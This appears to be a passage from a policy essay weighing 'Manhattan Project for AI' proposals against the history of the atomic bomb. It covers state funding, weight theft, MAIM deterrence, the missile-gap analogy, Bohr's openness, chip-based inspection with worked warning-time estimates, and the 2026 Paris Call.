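The Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, has been especially keen on the comparison. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to Rebecca Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). The department wrote on X that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", in a post quoted by Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* In November 2025 the White House put the department in charge of the Genesis Mission, which officials also compared to the Manhattan Project.

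Genesis is much milder than the slogan of a "Manhattan Project for AI", because it pays for scientists to use AI and does not put the government in charge of building AGI. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that it aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. It gives research teams money and a shared platform of AI and supercomputers. The Department of Energy, which uses the words "Super Intelligence" for this work, counts 297 projects in the first year in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Graham (2026) reports in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that a batch of larger awards that October came to $159 million.

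The Genesis Mission is also short of money. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that about fifteen federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. But both houses of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft in November 2026 would give Genesis at most about $468 million. The programme's director, Darío Gil, told Wilkinson that its impact was "limited by funding". Zhang writes that Gil has also had to deny reports that his office was diverting money from other research.

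Some people want the Manhattan Project's public funding or state control without the race. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes spending several billion dollars of public money to study what larger models can do before they are worth selling. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), wants state control because he thinks AI is too dangerous to leave to billionaires. The table compares the main proposals.

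| Proposal | Crash spending | State control | Secrecy | Race to a decisive weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls of about 2018 | Yes | Usually unspecified | Usually unspecified | Sometimes |
| Situational Awareness | Yes | Yes, probably by contract | Yes | Yes |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Yes | By contract only | Not mentioned | A race to AGI |
| Genesis Mission | Modest | Over the programme, not the companies | Little | Mostly in slogans |

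### Would a state project add money?

The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of US GDP in 1944, its peak year. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, put the same share today at $100 billion, though it is nearer $125 billion now that US GDP is roughly $31 trillion. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and early in 2026 they announced plans to spend more than $600 billion that year, mostly on AI data centres. Some of the planned spending is for warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and sites abroad, but even half of it would be more than twice the $125 billion.

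Money would not be the main thing a state project added. Martin and Halina had thought it might take the whole world several decades to invest in AI on the scale of the Manhattan Project. But in 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* that large companies were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects".

A government could still pay for work that companies neglect. The Foundation for American Innovation wants it to fund training runs with no obvious commercial value, and Chessen and Martell want research into alternatives to the designs behind today's language models. Otherwise, the state would mainly contribute its authority. It could put AI orders ahead of other customers', press companies to pool their researchers and chips, and bring in the intelligence agencies to protect them.

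Private money also makes the race harder to stop. The historian Adam Tooze, in *Against historic normalization* (2026), repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Tooze thinks that AI, driven by greed and financial engineering, is quite unlike the work of "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls". A government that took charge of AI development would face this problem too, because pausing would now hurt investors across the economy.

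### The case for a state project

The best argument for a Manhattan Project for AI is that it could protect models from theft. A trained AI model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Stalin's spies got him the design of a bomb, but he still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who stole the weights of a superintelligence would need only enough chips to run it. Aschenbrenner argues that a private company probably cannot protect its weights from the full force of Chinese espionage. That would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection for data centres, and he thinks only the government could provide all of these.

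He expects the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories to be one reason the government gets involved. He also thinks that cheaper ways of training models will become national secrets, so the researchers who know them will become part of a secret project too. A commenter on the LessWrong post *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* summarises this reasoning and finds it plausible.

Congress is already worried about Chinese theft of American AI. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) describes a June hearing at which some witnesses said that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others warned against broad anti-China measures. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. This finding supports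 the case for a guarded laboratory less than it appears to, because extraction usually means asking a model many questions and training another model on the answers. Outsiders can do this as long as the developer sells access to the model.

Military secrecy did not work very well in the original Manhattan Project. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* credits the army with building the secret cities and securing the facilities where the scientists worked. Soviet spies still got in. A state AI project would probably be harder to steal from than a start-up, but its secrets might still get out.

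Aschenbrenner also thinks that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, so the United States cannot risk an authoritarian state getting there first. He objects, too, to chief executives controlling what would at first be the most powerful weapon. Elected governments have courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies, he says, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. These arguments are persuasive if superintelligence is like a weapon, but following them would give one government more power than any government has had, and he admits that he is not confident it would be competent.

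### Rivals, real and imagined

Other countries might try to stop an American project before it finished. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that the leading state would endanger every country if it lost control of its AI, and could threaten its rivals' survival if it kept control, so rivals have a strong reason to sabotage the project. They could use cyberattacks to spoil training runs, or even strike data centres. Aschenbrenner also expects sabotage, but concludes that the United States should defend its data centres and win the race.

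Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to use the threat as a deterrent, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. No state would bid for dominance, because the others would wreck the attempt. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to explain in advance how a confrontation would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and allow some transparency about the work inside them.

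The main criticism of MAIM is that it is not much like nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an obvious attack. Under MAIM, a state has to act before any attack, based on its own estimate of how close a rival is to superintelligence. From outside, a data centre on the verge of a breakthrough may look just like one serving customers. A government that guesses wrong either attacks a nuclear power for no reason or acts too late. Transparency would help, but rivals who trusted each other enough to allow much of it might not need to threaten sabotage.

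The race may also be partly imaginary, as the race with Germany was after 1942. An opinion piece in Common Dreams cites this history to argue against a second Manhattan Project. The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the Gaither Report warned of a "missile gap". American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, did not join its generous pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect. In 1961 a new estimate found that the Soviet Union had four of these missiles, while the United States had about forty.

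In both cases, fear of a rival sped up the building of dangerous weapons. Secrecy also helped prolong the missile-gap error, because the 1961 estimate that showed there was no gap was classified above top secret, and few of the people who believed in the gap could read it.

The House Homeland Security Committee says that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese models, which are cheap and nearly as good as the best, and that the Chinese state backs their spread to make other countries dependent on them. But only a Chinese crash programme to build superintelligence would justify an American one on the grounds its supporters give, and a policy of winning customers is not such a programme. Governments can also underestimate a rival, as most American officials did when they expected the Soviet bomb years later than it came. The risk of error in either direction is a good reason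 to spend heavily on intelligence about Chinese AI before starting a sprint, which the Allies largely failed to do with Germany.

### If nobody can control the result

Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, replied to the commission's recommendation a day after it appeared. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he called an AGI race "a suicide race". He argued that a system better than people at all thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself very quickly, and that nobody knows how to predict or control such a system. Competition would leave no time to find out, so the winner would lose control of the technology just as the loser would have. Tegmark wants the United States to build "Tool AI" instead, which means systems that strengthen particular fields such as medicine, science and defence.

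He overstates the agreement among experts. Many think control is a hard problem that researchers may solve, and he is unfair to accuse the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is controllable. But his argument requires only the weaker claim that the problem may still be unsolved when somebody wins the race. It is also compatible with a programme like Genesis, which resembles what he recommends.

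Aschenbrenner shares the worry about control but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that competing companies will not slow down for one another, while a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. He imagines officials wondering whether to delay a training run for three months because of ambiguous warning signs, while also learning that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Officials running a project meant to win would find it very hard to wait, so the plan works only if the lead is large and the security holds.

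### Secrecy and the wonder weapon

Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, want a large national AI programme but think the Manhattan Project is the wrong model. They argue that secret, military and centralised development would make the public suspicious of AI, and that people do not adopt technology they distrust. Their example is nuclear power, which by their count has killed eleven people in the United States in seventy years but lost public trust partly because people associated it with the bomb. They would copy the Apollo programme, which was civilian, public and broadly beneficial. They also doubt that the United States would win a contest to build power stations and data centres, since China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035.

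Apollo was also a race with a communist rival, and its spending reached a similar share of GDP, so Chessen and Martell mainly object to the Manhattan Project's secrecy and military purpose. They still need some secrecy, because they want the government to help protect the most expensive models from theft. A programme could keep weights secret while being open about its aims, spending and safety test results, but the Manhattan Project is not an example of that.

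They also reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" that would give its owner a decisive advantage simply by existing. They expect AGI to be useful in so many fields that the country that applies it best will gain the most. Martin and Halina similarly compared AI to the electrical grid, which spread piecemeal from private companies and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. On this view, a government can keep its military applications of AI secret without taking over the AI industry, much as it protects the design of a fighter aircraft without owning every aluminium factory.

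Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear technology had civilian uses too, and that companies will be free to develop civilian uses of superintelligence once the dangerous period has passed. The disagreement depends on whether the first superintelligence would bring a sudden military advantage. If it would, its many peaceful uses don't make the first few months any safer. If capabilities arrive gradually and rivals copy them quickly, there may never be a moment when one country has won.

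Gibbons wrote in War on the Rocks in September 2026 that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, and that three aspects of them need more scrutiny: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She finds the comparison useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But the comparison fails on how the harm happens. A missile does its damage within about half an hour of the order, whereas a released model does harm later, when people use it to make biological weapons, for example, or to attack power grids. Gibbons quotes two other experts who say that nothing in the nuclear world is comparable to releasing such a capability to the public. She wants the US government to have space and time to deal with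 these threats, and a race would reduce both.

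## Whether Bohr's openness and nuclear inspection could work for AI

People who want governments to agree to limit an AI race often cite Niels Bohr. In 1944 he argued that no country could keep the bomb to itself for long, that secrecy would make rivals suspect the worst, and that the best time to approach them was before anyone had the weapon. AI differs from the bomb on each of these points, and it has no material that inspectors can guard as easily as enriched uranium.

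### Two kinds of openness

The openness Bohr proposed was between governments. People often confuse it with publishing research, or with releasing a model's weights so that anyone can run and alter it. The confusion is partly due to Bohr himself, who believed in both kinds of openness. Ord records that he opposed scientific secrecy on principle because he thought it threatened a science that should rise above national disputes. But his wartime proposal to Roosevelt asked for much less than an end to scientific secrecy.

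A government could tell its rivals how many large training runs were under way, and let inspectors confirm the number, without publishing anything about how the models work. Conversely, a company could release the weights of its current model without telling anyone what it is training next. Its rivals would gain a useful tool but learn little about the next model, which is what they fear.

### Bohr's premises, applied to AI

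The claim that no monopoly would last is even stronger for AI than it was for the bomb. By Ord's dates, the Soviet Union was four years behind the United States with the atomic bomb and between one and three years behind with the hydrogen bomb, depending on which Soviet test one counts. AI companies have caught up faster. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of its reasoning from users. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1 on many tests.

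The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a general reason for this in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*. The cost of a new technical advance falls steeply with time, so an advance that is impossible in one decade is almost inevitable in a later one. The Manhattan Project was so expensive because it built the bomb as soon as anyone could have. Barak expects AGI to become easier to build in the same way. The main exception would be a superintelligence that gave its owner a decisive advantage before anyone else caught up, and Bohr's argument does not cover that case.

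His second premise, that secrecy breeds suspicion, held even during the war. Ord writes that Soviet scientists realised in 1940 that the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had started disappearing from the journals. He thinks signs of the American work also sped up the German programme a little. Barak writes that after the war, inflated estimates of Soviet strength helped the Americans who wanted a hydrogen bomb get their way.

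AI companies advertise their products, so a rival government knows far more about American AI than most governments knew about Los Alamos. It doesn't know what the companies are training or using internally, and it will be most suspicious about that. Allies can be suspicious too. In June 2026 Anthropic took its two newest models offline to comply with a US government directive over a potential security issue. SecurityWeek reported that the dispute fuelled European distrust of American dominance in AI, and that President Macron of France pleaded with the United States not to keep the most advanced models to itself.

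Openness carries a risk here that Bohr could largely ignore. Ord argues that one of the most valuable secrets of the war was that a bomb was feasible, because governments hesitate to spend heavily on something that may never work. Stalin expanded his programme again as soon as Hiroshima showed that a bomb could be built. A government that told its rivals about a promising new route to superintelligence might prompt them to follow it. This risk is smaller when the rivals already believe superintelligence is achievable, as the largest AI powers mostly do.

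Bohr's advice to approach rivals before anyone has the weapon fits AI least well. AI may never have a moment like the first bomb test, because models improve every few months and officials in Washington already describe the work as a race. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so an early agreement about one is still possible. But the wartime alliance Bohr hoped to build on has no counterpart today.

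Political support for drastic measures also tends to come late. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* says governments take radical proposals seriously under two conditions: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics. In 1946 governments had seen what the bomb did to two cities, but a future technology may not cause such visible harm before they try to control it. Governments are most willing to make an offer after a disaster, when it looks less sincere than it would have beforehand.

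In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe studied the attempts to control atomic energy between 1944 and 1951. They conclude that radical schemes can win broad backing when a technology threatens human existence, but that this backing can be "tenuous and cynical". Support for international control was like this during the Baruch Plan talks.

### Counting chips as inspectors count uranium

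Nuclear inspection works as well as it does because bombs need a rare material. Rhodes told Patel that the hard part of building a weapon is getting the material, and that the design is comparatively easy. A Manhattan Project scientist had told him that dropping one piece of uranium onto another from about six feet could cause a sizeable nuclear explosion. Rhodes was glad that the material was so hard to make, because "it's something you can protect". Inspectors can concentrate on a few kinds of plant and track the material by weight. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly what a country needs for a first bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month.

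The nearest equivalent to uranium for AI is compute, the chips and computing power that train and run models. A leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of them, with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Chips are also harder to hide than uranium in one respect, because the core of a bomb is about the size of a softball, while 100,000 chips fill a very large building and use as much electricity as 100,000 American homes.

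Groves tried to control the supply of uranium, much as the United States now restricts exports of advanced chips. Ord says that by the end of the war America and Britain held about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. The shortage slowed the Soviet Union down, and the head of its programme thought uranium captured in Germany had brought his first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. But Groves, Rhodes told Patel, had not considered that a country the size of the Soviet Union would have its own uranium. Chip factories are much harder to build than mines, so export controls may work for longer, though a large industrial country will probably get round them eventually.

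The comparison fails once somebody has trained a model. Rhodes told Patel that people built nuclear weapons and can take them apart, and even put the ore back in the ground. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters fit on a portable drive, and no government could prove that it had destroyed every copy. The amount of uranium in a bomb has changed relatively little, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result, so any limit on the number of chips goes out of date.

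Chips are also harder to supervise because nearly everyone uses them. Before the war, Rhodes said, uranium was used mainly to glaze pottery. The chips that could train a dangerous model also answer customers' questions, recommend films and help design drugs, and private companies own most of them. Nuclear power posed a milder version of this problem, which the Acheson–Lilienthal plan proposed to solve through ownership by an international authority. No government is likely to hand the data centres of Amazon or Microsoft to such an authority. An AI agreement would therefore have to rely on inspection, which the plan rejected as insufficient by itself and which is harder in data centres than in nuclear facilities.

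### How much warning would inspectors give?

Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the 1946 plan relied on transparency rather than immediate punishment. Its value therefore depended on how much warning it gave. Rhodes suggested to Patel that other countries would have six months to a year to try diplomacy, then conventional war, and finally to build their own bombs. He called this arrangement "deterrence without weapons". Patel objected that diplomacy and fighting would use up the time, and the violator might have its bomb before anyone else had started building one.

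A rough calculation shows how this might work for AI. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and a government secretly carries out a run of that size in a lawful data centre with 100,000 chips. If each chip is rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the same as Nvidia's H100 of 2022, and manages 40 per cent of that in practice, the chips together do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The run then takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. Ten times as many chips would need about 29 days, if they worked together equally well.

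| Step | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move customers' work elsewhere and load the data | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | Assumption |
| Train the model | 290 days | 29 days | Arithmetic, from an assumed run size and chip speed |
| Refine and test it | 2 months | 2 months | Assumption |
| Put it to use | A few days | A few days | Assumption |
| Total | About a year | About three and a half months | |

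Warning time begins only when the operation is discovered. If inspectors took three months to discover the smaller operation, other countries would have about nine months left, which is within Rhodes's range. If inspectors took three months to discover the larger one, other countries would have about two weeks. Inspectors who visited a few times a year could miss the larger operation altogether, so the agreement would need almost continuous monitoring of the largest sites, perhaps through meters on the power supply and records kept by the chips.

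Better algorithms would make a fixed limit less effective over time. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, an equally capable model would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations two years later. The 100,000 chips could do that in 32 days, and the run would be well under the limit. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more ordinary commercial work under inspection.

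Building a secret data centre from scratch would take longer. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in about four months, but it bought them openly and did not have to hide its electricity supply. Theft would be much quicker, because a government that stole finished weights could skip everything in the table except the last step. Counting chips would give little warning of a theft, which is the best reason for guarding weights closely under any agreement.

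### What secrecy did to the Soviet programme

Barak distinguishes between keeping the Manhattan Project's existence secret and keeping its technical details secret. Hiding its existence did nothing to prevent an arms race, because Stalin knew about it, but the technical details his spies obtained were very useful to him. By this reasoning, Bohr was right to want governments to talk about the project, and Groves was right to guard the designs.

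According to Ord, the Soviet Union received a summary of the British report, which eventually persuaded Washington to commit to building a bomb, at about the same time as American scientists saw it. In 1943 the Soviets learned that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb. In *Dark Sun*, Rhodes estimated that spying saved them two years, mainly because of that discovery, though he later gave Patel a different account.

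Deleting a secret from a published document could draw attention to it. Three days after Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that was meant to set limits on what scientists could discuss in public. One sentence mentioned reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and slow or stop the reaction. The government removed that sentence from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and realised that it must be important.

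Ord concludes that an AI laboratory with security as tight as Los Alamos's would still lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. He therefore rejects the plan of building powerful AI first and then using the lead over rivals to make it safe, because there would be almost no lead. He argues that safety research has to go on alongside capabilities research. He concedes that Soviet spying may have been unusually successful because so many educated people in the West sympathised with communism, but he suspects spying will work well again.

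The case for strict secrecy is stronger for AI than it was for the bomb, because the technical details are more useful on their own. A better training method may take only a few pages to describe, and anyone with enough chips can use it immediately. Secrecy about details has worked before. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly, so they relied on heavy water, whose supply the Allies could attack. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably contributed to the Germans' reliance on heavy water, though he adds that Soviet scientists published good graphite measurements in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently never noticed.

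Strict secrecy also has a drawback, because AI can help defenders as well as attackers. Barak points out that hackers can use it to find flaws in software, and so can the companies that need to fix them. A government that kept its best models secret would deny them to those companies. Nobody lost a comparable benefit when Groves kept the design of the bomb secret.

Guarding weights and methods is compatible with Bohr's openness up to a point. Inspectors can count chips, measure power and estimate the size of a training run without learning how the model works. But as algorithms improve, the size of a run becomes a less reliable guide to what the model will be able to do. Inspectors would then have to examine the methods and the model, which governments will be least willing to show them. A workable agreement probably needs a way for inspectors to test a model without being able to copy it.

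### How far governments have gone

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron launched on 9 November 2026, is the most detailed recent statement. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI.

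The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and will publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to being able to shut models down, even during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies promise to share information about serious incidents, and governments will give whistleblowers confidential ways to report concerns.

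Some of this is something like the openness Bohr meant, especially the disclosure of risks from models that companies use only internally. However, the information mostly goes from companies to governments and the public. No government agrees to tell another about its military AI or to admit foreign inspectors. The Government.nl text mentions verification once, in a list of priorities, and doesn't specify who would verify what. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the call sets no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

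Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres went further and urged governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) says he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Speaking to the Security Council the next day, he asked for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", Xinhua reported.

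Guterres's call is a request, so it binds nobody, and there is no list of countries that refused it. He leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to decide whether to pursue it. The US government has so far preferred a lighter approach. In September, President Trump brought together AI executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

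The Paris Call requires too little of governments to be the test of sincerity Bohr had in mind. A country could sign it and still refuse every inspector. The absence of the United States and China does not show how either would respond to a proposal for mutual inspection of their largest data centres.
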